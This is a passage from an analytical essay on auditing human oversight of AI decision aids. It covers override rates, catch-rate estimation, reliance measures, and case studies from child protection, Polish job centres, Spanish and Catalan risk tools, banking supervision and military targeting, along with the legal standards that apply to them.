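Counts of approvals and interruptions don't show whether reviewers catch errors, and the measures that do take more work. The easiest signs to collect are in data the software already logs, such as how long each decision took. Stronger measures require someone to find out which recommendations were wrong. The most informative also require a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the recommendation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most empirical research on oversight uses artificial tasks and proxy measures, so there is little evidence about how people review AI in real settings.

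### Time, clicks and reasons

Decision time is better at ruling out careful review than at confirming it. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim, for example, is too short for careful review. For other jobs, an auditor can work out a minimum reading time. If a target file contains 1,500 words and an officer reads 250 words a minute, she needs six minutes to read it. If she approves it in 20 seconds, she didn't read the whole file, unless she had seen it earlier. But having the file open for six minutes doesn't prove that she read it, because she may have been on the phone.

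Average review times can mislead. An average of two minutes could come from an officer who spends ten seconds on nine files in ten and more than 18 minutes on the tenth. Whether that is safe depends on whether she can recognise a doubtful file in ten seconds. Officers who know that someone is timing them can also leave files open for longer.

A log of the documents an officer opened is more specific. Suppose a depot has become a school, and the only evidence is a playground visible in a recent satellite image. If the officer never opened the image, she could not have found the error there, but a record that she opened it doesn't establish that she noticed the playground.

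People can be busy and confident without noticing errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and some visibly failed them. Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they felt highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others misread the evidence of it. In earlier interviews, one regular AI user admitted to not examining much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". Low activity is also ambiguous, because someone who hardly touches the keyboard may be reading carefully.

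Written reasons are most useful when they contain a fact that someone can check. An auditor can compare "the vehicle is an ambulance" with the image, but can do little with "insufficient confidence". Organisations that ask for reasons only when someone overrides the aid, as many hospitals do, don't learn why reviewers approved the other recommendations. Asking for a reason every time would probably produce a lot of copied text, so it may be better to ask for reasons for a small random sample of approvals.

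If the software assigns cases at random, differences between reviewers' override rates can reveal errors in their reviews. A reviewer who overrides 2% of recommendations and one who overrides 10% would disagree about at least 8% of cases if they reviewed the same ones. Whenever they disagree about whether a recommendation is wrong, one of them must be mistaken, though the log can't show which. Similar rates don't rule out errors, because all the reviewers may be using the same outdated database.

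Random assignment also helps to interpret changes over time. If cases arrive in random order and a reviewer's override rate falls during every shift, she is probably getting tired, because the aid's errors should be no rarer late in the shift than early on. A fall over several months is harder to interpret, since the aid may have improved.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection rates, reasons and review time alongside reviews of individual cases to verify that human supervision is real.

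### Auditing the approvals

To estimate the catch rate, auditors have to check some of the recommendations the reviewer accepted as well as those she rejected. Suppose she receives 10,000 recommendations and rejects 100. Auditors check all 100 and find that 60 were wrong. They also check a random 500 of the 9,900 she accepted and find that 10 were wrong.

Ten errors in 500 is 2%, which suggests about 198 errors among all 9,900 accepted recommendations. With the 60 she caught, that makes 258 errors. The table shows what follows, with 95% ranges that allow for chance in the sample of 500:

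| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accepted | 2% of 9,900 | 198 | 95 to 361 |
| Aid error rate | 258 / 10,000 | 2.6% | 1.6% to 4.2% |
| Catch rate | 60 / 258 | 23% | 14% to 39% |
| False-rejection rate | 40 / 9,742 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Override precision | 60 / 100 | 60% | none, as auditors checked every rejection |

The central estimate is that the reviewer missed more than three quarters of the errors, and even at the favourable end of the range the reviewer missed at least 61%. An auditor who checked only the rejections would not see these missed errors, and might be satisfied because most of the rejections were justified.

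The range is wide because the auditors found only ten errors among the approvals. If they had checked 2,000 approvals and found 40 errors, the estimate would still be 23%, but the range would narrow to about 18% to 30%. Checking that many files may cost more than the original review, particularly if adjudicators spend longer on each one.

In the signal detection model, the audit's catch rate of 23% and false-rejection rate of 0.4% imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9. The reviewer is therefore fairly good at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, but she rejects only on very strong evidence. If her threshold is the best one for her own priorities, she treats a missed error as only about one and a half times as bad as a needless rejection. That might be reasonable when the recommendation concerns a vitamin test, but hardly when it concerns a missile. Her organisation could probably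 catch more errors by making it easier for her to reject recommendations, without training her to read files better.

Auditors can use their time better by checking a larger share of the approvals they suspect, such as the very fast ones, but they then have to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose the reviewer approved 900 recommendations in a few seconds each and took longer to approve the other 9,000. Auditors check 250 from each group and find eight errors among the fast approvals and two among the slow ones. Scaled up to the full groups, that is about 29 errors among the fast approvals and 72 among the slow ones, or 101 in total. If the auditors instead applied the combined rate of ten errors in 500 to all 9,900 approvals, they would estimate 198.

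The adjudicators will make mistakes too, and these matter a lot when real errors are rare. If they wrongly mark 1% of the correct approvals they check as errors, about five of the ten errors they found in the original sample were really correct approvals. The estimated number of accepted errors then falls from 198 to about 100, and the catch rate rises from 23% to 38%. It helps if adjudicators don't know what the aid recommended or what the reviewer decided, since they may have automation bias too.

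A catch rate counts every error equally, whereas Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A sample of 500 is usually too small to detect rare disasters. Even if none of the 500 sampled approvals was a strike on a school, as many as 0.6% of all approvals, or 59 of the 9,900, could plausibly have been. Auditors who care most about schools should therefore check every approved target near a school.

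An organisation can also test people and AI together before it starts using the AI. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits with known answers. For each agent, they looked for a rule for sending answers to a human that would make the combined system reliable enough with the least human review, then tested that rule on new cases. Two of the agents were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its answers and the other only 29.6%, presumably because the second agent's stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. The method requires the organisation to specify how well its human reviewers perform, so the result could be unreliable if their catch rate is a guess.

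### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers compare how people treated correct and incorrect recommendations in real decisions. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores reports from 1 to 20, using records such as a family's earlier contact with welfare services and the courts. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the investigation mandatory, though staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

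A fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so staff saw some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen.

Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the tool had labelled mandatory, so they overrode 34% of the labels. When the recalculated score did not justify the label, they investigated 57% and overrode 43%. The 34% includes these incorrect labels, so staff must have overridden fewer than 34% of the correct ones. The gap between the override rates for incorrect and correct labels is therefore more than nine percentage points.

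Staff did even better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the families investigated, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff had recognised real need, although selective labels limit the comparison because nobody knows what investigating the remaining families would have found.

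Staff took some account of the tool. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for a mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such reports.

This is some of the best evidence that experienced people can override a machine selectively when the stakes are high. But "incorrect" means only that the displayed score differed from the recalculated one, which could also be a poor prediction about a particular child. The 43% is not quite a catch rate, because some families with an incorrect mandatory label may have needed an investigation anyway.

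The fault also did not affect families at random. A zero was an error only if the family had a record, and calls about such families may have sounded more serious. Staff may have investigated because of the call, without noticing that the score was odd. That still counts as genuine judgment as defined here, because the decision followed the facts about the child, but it doesn't show that staff are good at spotting faulty software.

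The staff also had unusual advantages. They heard the call, could look up the records the tool had misread, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the tool already in place would do as well.

### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

In the made-up audit, the reviewer accepted an estimated 198 wrong recommendations, but the audit did not estimate how many of those cases she would have decided correctly without the aid. Her organisation could find out by recording her own decision before showing her the aid's recommendation, as the drone and aircraft experiments did.

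Suppose these records show that she initially had the right answer in 75 of the 258 cases where the aid was wrong, and kept it in 60. She gave up only 15 correct answers, so she mainly needs better information or training. If she instead had the right answer in 200 of those cases and kept it in 60, she gave up 140 correct answers after seeing the aid's, and better information would do little good if she went on deferring. Her 100 rejections and 23% catch rate would be the same either way.

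Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turn this idea into a pair of measures. They leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the advice, because agreement doesn't reveal whom the person is relying on. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong:

RSR = (cases where the person kept the right answer) / (all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong)

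Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right:

RAIR = (cases where the person switched to the right answer) / (all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right)

The reviewer's RSR is 80% in the first version of the audit and 30% in the second. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both RSR and RAIR, while a reviewer who never changed her mind would have an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of zero.

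Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw an AI's answer after each one, and could then change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right half the time. For about half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its answer.

| Group | Switched to right advice (RAIR) | Kept the right answer (RSR) | Switched to wrong advice |
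|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30% | 72% | 28% |
| Highlighted words | 39% | 69% | 31% |

People without explanations switched their answer almost as often when the AI's advice was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%). This makes it hard to accept the paper's interpretation of the 72% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice fairly well. People who changed their answer at random three times in ten would score about the same. Anyone who switches at random with probability p has a RAIR of p and an RSR of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The two measures add up to 1.01 in the group without explanations and 1.08 in the group with them. The highlighted words may therefore have helped a little, but neither group was significantly more accurate with the AI than alone.

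Other experiments show why researchers need both measures. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than those that only listed the features behind the AI's answer, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Judged by RAIR alone, the examples would look like a success, although they may have made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

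A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people don't catch more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If an aid is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will tend to raise a score that combines cases of right and wrong advice.

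Researchers have not settled on a standard measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists studies that report the two kinds of reliance separately, add them, take their ratio, or treat them as two dimensions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that when a person abandons a wrong answer for the AI's right one, some researchers call it "correct AI reliance" and others "beneficial over-reliance". The review adds that there is still little research on whether these measures are valid across fields. An auditor would do better to publish the underlying counts, so that others can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

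Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's recommendation takes time, and they may put little effort into it if they know that advice is coming. It may also change how they use the advice. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting rearrest, people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation ended up about as accurate as people who saw it from the start. But *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and questioned whether the two groups were so similar. An organisation could limit both problems by asking for a first answer in only a random sample of cases.

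### Deferring too much and deferring in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues separate two mistakes that RSR and RAIR mix together. A reviewer may follow the aid too often or too rarely overall. She may also follow it about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases.

One method defines a reviewer's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own first answer. It then compares her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always chooses the answer more likely to lead to a good outcome.

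Suppose a reviewer and an aid disagree about 100 targets, and later checks show that the aid was right about 70 and the reviewer about 30. Each correct decision earns one point.

| Decision-maker | Kept her own answer | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid (baseline, R₀) | 0 cases | 70 |
| Actual reviewer (B) | 10 cases, right in 6 | 72 |
| Ideal choice of 10 cases (Rᵐ) | 10 cases, right in 9 | 78 |
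| Ideal choice of any number (R) | 25 cases, right in 20 | 85 |

The most that she could add to the baseline is R − R₀, or 15 correct decisions. She adds two. The rest divides into two losses:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀) = 7 / 15 = 47%

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀) = 6 / 15 = 40%

The reviewer loses seven correct decisions because she trusts herself in only 10 cases instead of 25, and six more because she picks the wrong 10. Telling her to trust herself more would help reduce the first loss, and better evidence about when the aid fails would help reduce the second. The points can also reflect the consequences, so that approving a strike on a clinic loses far more points than dropping an empty warehouse from the list.

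This distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who gave people AI help with law-school admission questions. The researchers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it too much, but that this hurt their results very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their results far more, so warning people to be more sceptical would have achieved little.

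Estimating what an ideal decision-maker could have achieved is difficult. If every case is unique, a researcher who knows all the answers can always find a pattern that fits them, which makes the ideal look better than anyone could be in practice. Guo and colleagues also grouped similar cases to get a more cautious estimate and report that their conclusions held. A headquarters with 100 disagreements, many never resolved, would struggle to do this.

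### How much of the outcome the human determines

Another approach is to measure how much the human affects what happens, without asking whether the effect is good. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on entropy, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. For a machine that classifies objects and a human who makes the final decision, the human's share of responsibility is

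H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the human's decision and Y is the machine's classification. H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the classification. The share of uncertainty that remains, H(X|Y)/H(X), is zero if the human always does what the machine indicates, and 1 if the human's decisions are unrelated to it.

Suppose a machine examines 20,000 objects and classifies half of them as targets. An officer rejects 100 of the 10,000 targets and otherwise follows the machine. Her share is about 4%, whether she chose the 100 carefully, as North's officers did, or rejected them for lack of aircraft, as South's did. If she tossed a coin for each of the 10,000 targets, her share would rise to 62%. So the measure shows how far the machine's output determines the result, but a reckless officer can have a higher share than a careful one.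 An officer who reads every file and independently agrees with the machine each time has a share of zero.

The calculation also needs data on the objects that the machine did not classify as targets. If the log contains only recommendations to strike, Y never changes, so the formula would attribute all the variation to the human.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon whose operator can approve or stop each attack. They assumed that a fifth of the objects were real targets, and that the operator combined the machine's classification with her own observations as well as possible. When the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the operator's, her share fell below 20%, and at three times it was close to zero. With such a good machine, the best decision was nearly always to agree, so her small share wasn't a sign of laziness. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the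 loop doesn't ensure a meaningful role for that person.

People may also contribute too much. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which the model's predictions correlated strongly with what participants did. The exception was people who were poor at the task but had a very good machine. They relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than was best for the results.

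### When nobody can establish the truth about a target

Most of these measures require someone to establish which recommendations were wrong, and in war that may be impossible. A strike can destroy the building and kill the people who could have explained what was in it, and the enemy may control the site. If a commander rejects a target, there is no strike to investigate, and the military may never learn what the target was. Even a survivor's account may not resolve who or what was hit, as in the dispute over the men in the vehicle near Barisha.

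An audit in these conditions should report the unresolved cases separately. Suppose investigators check 500 of the 9,900 approvals in the earlier example and confirm that 300 were right and 10 were wrong, but can't decide about the other 190. The share of wrong approvals in the sample could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. If the 60 caught errors are certain, the catch rate is between 1.5% and 23%, before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out the unresolved cases would give a single figure, but it would assume that they resemble the resolved ones. The unresolved cases may well include a higher share of wrong approvals, since a military may investigate most thoroughly where it already has good intelligence.

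Even this audit can support criticism of the review, because the ten confirmed errors show that the reviewer caught at most about a quarter of the errors, or at most about two fifths after allowing for chance. It is much less useful for showing that review worked, because any unresolved case might be another missed error.

Auditors can learn more from the file than from the target. They can check whether the evidence was recent, came from independent sources, and supported the recommendation when the officer approved it. In the Minab case, an auditor could have noticed that the database entry was years old and that newer imagery showed a separate building, without knowing who was inside. This method measures errors that the officer could have discovered. But the auditor must check sources beyond the database the officer used, or the same outdated entry will mislead them both.

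A military can also measure deference without knowing which recommendations were correct. It could ask officers to assess a random sample of targets using the underlying intelligence before they see the machine's recommendations. If an officer initially disagrees with 15 of 100 recommendations but rejects only one, she deferred in 14 of 15 disagreements. The machine may have been right each time, but there would be good reason to examine those 14 files closely. If she disagreed with only one recommendation from the start, her 1% override rate reflects her own reading of the evidence, though the evidence may still have been wrong.

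This would be practical for targets that staff plan days in advance, but much less so for a crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile. Auditors can plant known errors where it is safe to do so, such as in a training exercise, and measure how many of them officers catch without establishing the truth about any real target. For real strikes, the military would also have to keep collecting evidence afterwards about whom it had hit.

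## Override rates as evidence for regulators, courts and auditors

Regulators and courts rarely have an audit of this kind. Often they have only the share of recommendations that staff accepted, which critics have cited against public systems in Poland, Spain and Catalonia.

### Job-centre profiles in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. Staff interviewed each person, and the software added up points for the answers and proposed a group. People in the second group could apply for most kinds of help, such as training or subsidised work, while those in the third could get very little. Staff could change the proposed group if they entered a reason.

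Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, used ministry documents to show that staff accepted 99.4% of the proposals in the first six months, and more than half changed none. The researchers concluded that the system was working almost automatically. The ministry instead took the small number of corrections as a sign that the tool measured what it should, although its own documents show that it knew staff avoided making corrections.

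An error rate for the Polish tool might have settled the disagreement, but none existed. Most countries that profile the unemployed predict who will be out of work for a long time, and officials can later check those predictions. The Polish tool was meant to measure "employment potential", which nobody can observe, and the ministry never properly tested whether the tool measured it.

The best evidence of rubber-stamping comes from the researchers' 2019 survey in 190 job centres. 9% of staff never corrected results that seemed wrong to them, and another 24% usually didn't. These people were approving results they disagreed with, which the 99.4% alone could not show. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* says corrections were rare because staff had little time and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. But 58% of those surveyed said they always or usually corrected results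 that seemed wrong, so the charge of rubber-stamping doesn't fit everyone.

Some staff also had more influence than the count of corrections suggests. They asked jobseekers questions that sounded open-ended, then picked the closest answer from a fixed list. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes staff who adjusted the profile to suit what the jobseeker wanted. If a clerk did this by choosing answers that led to a suitable group, the log would show that she accepted the computer's recommendation, even though her choices had determined it.

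Poland's government abolished the system for a different reason. In 2018 the Constitutional Court had ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use.

### Domestic violence scores in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence is likely to suffer it again. An officer enters her answers to a questionnaire, and the software produces a risk level that guides how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports about the same figure from officials.

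In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas inferred from the 95% figure that police were leaving the decision to an algorithm. Ministry sources replied, in a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, that the audit rested on only 31 interviews, compared with more than five million assessments. That is a fair criticism of the interview evidence, but it doesn't affect the 95% figure.

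About 8% of women whom the tool rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, reported being harmed again. The New York Times also found that, of 98 women whose killings a judicial review covered, the tool had rated 55 at negligible or low risk.

These figures don't show how many ratings an officer should have changed. If 14 in 100 women with similar answers suffer further violence, the rating may describe the group correctly, and the officer may have no way of knowing which 14. The meaning of the homicide figure depends on how many women received low ratings. If 90% of all women did, women with higher ratings were about seven times as likely to be killed as those with low ratings, so the tool was identifying women at greater risk. If only half did, women with low ratings were slightly more likely to be killed than the others.

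Harm figures can also leave out successful overrides. If an officer raises a woman's rating and the extra protection prevents an attack, the records show no further violence, so the override looks unnecessary.

A 95% acceptance rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Officers may have followed the score blindly, or they may have put everything they noticed into the questionnaire and had nothing to add. Investigators could learn more by reading the 55 files for signs of danger that the questions missed. In January 2025, Spain announced a major overhaul of the system, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

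### Prison risk ratings in Catalonia

Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to rate how likely inmates are to reoffend, which helps officials decide on parole and temporary release. About 100 staff called validators confirm or change the ratings. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes a senior official as saying that the validators' ratings matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* found changes in fewer than 5% of cases and listed this as a sign of missing human intervention.

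An official report from 2014 offers some data on accuracy. Among inmates who reoffended, RisCanvi had rated 77% as medium or high risk, and among those who did not, it had rated 57% as low risk. Of all the inmates rated medium or high, 82% did not reoffend. Those percentages imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 inmates:

| Rating | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
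| Medium or high | 84 | 383 | 18% |
| Low | 25 | 508 | 5% |

If a medium or high rating counts as a prediction that the inmate will reoffend, 408 of the 1,000 ratings were wrong. By that standard, review failed badly, because validators changed 5% of ratings and so could have corrected at most 50 of the errors, or 12%.

But the standard is harsh, because validators would have needed to know which 84 of the 467 inmates rated medium or high risk would commit another crime, and the files may not have contained anything to show this. The ratings did carry information about risk, since these inmates reoffended almost four times as often as those rated low. But an inmate can be a real risk and still never reoffend. The tool has also changed a lot since 2015, according to one of its creators.

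A later audit by the firm Dribia suggests a better test. It found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality in data from 2015 to 2020, but the tool failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend (Euronews, 2024). Validators could see an inmate's age and record, so an auditor could count how often they raised these inmates' ratings. If they raised these ratings no more often than other inmates', they were missing an error that experience might have taught them to notice.

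Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist, finds the tool about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If so, following it may do little harm on average. But if experts would be stricter without it, their near-total agreement with it suggests that it changes their decisions.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

Polish job centres asked staff for a reason only when they disagreed, which discourages overrides. Spanish prisons outside Catalonia have a similar rule. Their boards use a risk table from 1993 to help assess prisoners for temporary release, and must give special reasons if they contradict it, according to Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025). The table is right only 53% to 70% of the time, depending on the level of risk.

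Even under this rule, a high rate of agreement could overstate how much the table influences the boards. Ana Gordaliza, a prison educator who takes part in board meetings without a vote, told Civio that boards often use the table to give a "slightly scientific whitewash" to a decision they have already made. The table gives its maximum risk score to foreigners from outside the EU who have no ties to Spain. When a board thinks such a prisoner is ready for release, Gordaliza said, it doesn't mention the table and writes more about where he will stay and whether he uses drugs.

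The courts may give the table more weight. Civio found 250 provincial court rulings from 2024 that cited it. Judges relied on its result in 206 of them and used it to overrule the board in 37. A count of the boards' decisions would not show this influence.

The Polish ministry tried to make overrides easier by adding a menu of standard reasons for changing a profile. If an override rate rises after a reform like this, the old rule was probably suppressing disagreement.

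### Decisions based solely on automated processing

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An official's signature on the decision might seem enough to avoid the rule. Alejandro Huergo, a Spanish law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 "has a big hole" for tools like RisCanvi, whose results officials consider but need not follow.

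European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2017 that require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If someone routinely applies the machine's results without any real influence over them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, about a German company that sells credit scores. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. This pattern of agreement helped bring the score within Article 22, but the Court did not specify what rate of agreement is enough.

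In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. The drivers didn't need to prove how often staff agreed with the software, which would have been hard because Uber held the records.

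The UK's ICO comes closest to using override logs directly. In its guidance on AI and data protection, it tells organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject a system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed it, their decisions may count as solely automated. The second condition is essential because a careful reviewer of a very accurate tool would also agree routinely.

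### Duties to make intervention possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article sets no expected rate of disagreement with a system's output.

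After an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the duties for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. *El Estado algorítmico* uses VioGén and RisCanvi to argue that the oversight duty is ineffective in practice. Those tools are a good reason for doubt, but they can't show how the duty works, because police and prisons were using them long before it applied.

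The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a system built only to select targets. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or specify an override rate. American officials have argued that the right level varies with the weapon, the mission and the setting. That is reasonable, since an operator defending a ship from missiles can't study each one the way a planner studies a building. But such a flexible standard leaves outsiders with little to check, and a military could meet it with a weapon whose operators never refuse anything, as long as they could refuse.

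### Colorado's presumption

Colorado assumes that a score affects the person who sees it. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one that dropped mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026). The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules under the new law on 19 November.

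*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains what the rules mean for employers. If a tool ranks or scores a candidate and the employer reviews the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that the result materially influenced the decision. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the first name on the ranked list.

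Employers can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker analysed substantial information besides the score and had enough time, expertise and authority. They can also show that they made a decision contrary to the tool's output. The law therefore accepts overrides as evidence but sets no minimum number.

Evidence of independent review is a better sign of human judgment than an override alone, because a careless employer could reject a highly ranked candidate for no good reason. Even a well-founded override shows only that the manager looked beyond the score for that candidate.

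The rules also don't test whether review was careful. A manager who reads everything and gives the score some weight has used genuine judgment, even though the score influenced her. The presumption determines only whether the employer owes rejected candidates an explanation and, if they request it, a human review, not whether anyone discriminated.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but in early December 2026 the rules were not yet final. A court had also paused enforcement while it considered a challenge by the AI company xAI.

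### Banks and the opposite suspicion

Bank supervisors have long worried about too many overrides. Banks use statistical models to estimate whether borrowers will repay, and staff sometimes replace the model's rating with their own. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to track these overrides. The agencies said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved the results, often meant the model needed revision.

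In Europe, banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need must analyse how overridden loans later performed, including the results for each person responsible. In guidelines issued in 2017, the European Banking Authority also tells banks to set their own maximum acceptable override rate for each rating model.

Critics of military targeting worry about commanders who defer to the machine. Bank supervisors also have to worry about staff who evade it, because loan officers have their own interests. An officer who wants to close a deal might raise a borrower's rating, which makes a risky loan look safe and reduces the capital the bank must hold.

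Banks can usually see whether a borrower repaid, at least when they made the loan, so they can test whether overrides improved on the model. A 10% override rate followed by fewer defaults than the model predicted suggests that staff knew something useful. A military can't run the same test if it never learns who was in a building.

### What happens when the rate becomes a target

An agency criticised for overriding only 1% of recommendations could order its reviewers to reach 5%. They could meet that quota without reading anything.

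Suppose an AI system makes 200 errors in 10,000 recommendations, and a reviewer rejects 500 recommendations at random. On average, she will reject 10 of the wrong recommendations and 490 of the correct ones. Her 5% override rate may satisfy a regulator, even though she lets through about 190 of the 200 errors.

A quota can do more good if the reviewer has some skill and has been too reluctant to use it. Take the audited reviewer from the previous section, who rejected 100 of 10,000 recommendations and caught 60 of an estimated 258 errors. She now has to find another 400 to reject:

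| How she meets a 5% quota | Errors caught | Catch rate | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quota (1% rejected) | 60 | 23% | 40 |
| Picks the extra 400 at random | 68 | 26% | 432 |
| Picks the 400 most suspicious files left | about 140 | about 54% | about 360 |

The last row uses the signal detection model and assumes she keeps the same ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. She would catch more than twice as many errors. But the log would show a 5% override rate either way, so the agency would have to audit the files to tell whether its quota had worked.

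Reviewers under pressure will often prefer the rejections that cause them the least trouble. A targeting officer could reject empty warehouses that nobody was in a hurry to strike and approve the important targets her commander wanted. She might then catch fewer serious errors than if she rejected targets at random.

A ceiling on overrides distorts review in the other direction, by pushing reviewers to agree with the AI. If a bank officer has used up his allowed overrides by November, he may approve a rating he knows is wrong in December. Insurance staff who reportedly risked discipline for departing from an algorithm's estimates had a similar reason to accept them. Any fixed rate also becomes outdated as the AI changes. If the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, a reviewer who must still reject 5% of its recommendations will reject at least nine correct ones for every wrong one.

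### The rate as a trigger for inquiry

The override rate is still worth collecting because it can help a regulator choose where to start auditing approvals. Those audits are expensive, but an organisation can calculate the rate for every office each month at little cost.

In Poland, staff corrected 0.58% of profiles nationwide in the first six months, and almost a third of job centres corrected none. If every profile had a 0.58% chance of being corrected, an office that profiled 100 people would have a 56% chance of making no corrections, while an office that profiled 2,000 would have a chance of about one in 100,000. Zero corrections would be unsurprising in the small office, but an inspector should ask the large one why its staff made none. The answer might be that they had no time, that a manager discouraged corrections, or that they fixed mistakes while entering the answers.

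Sudden changes in override rates deserve the same attention. If an office's rate falls from 5% to 1% in the month after it loses half its staff, tired reviewers are a likely cause. If it falls in the month after a software update, the aid may have improved. A sharp rise could mean that the aid has begun to fail, which is the bank supervisors' concern. A regulator should therefore investigate both unusually high and unusually low rates.

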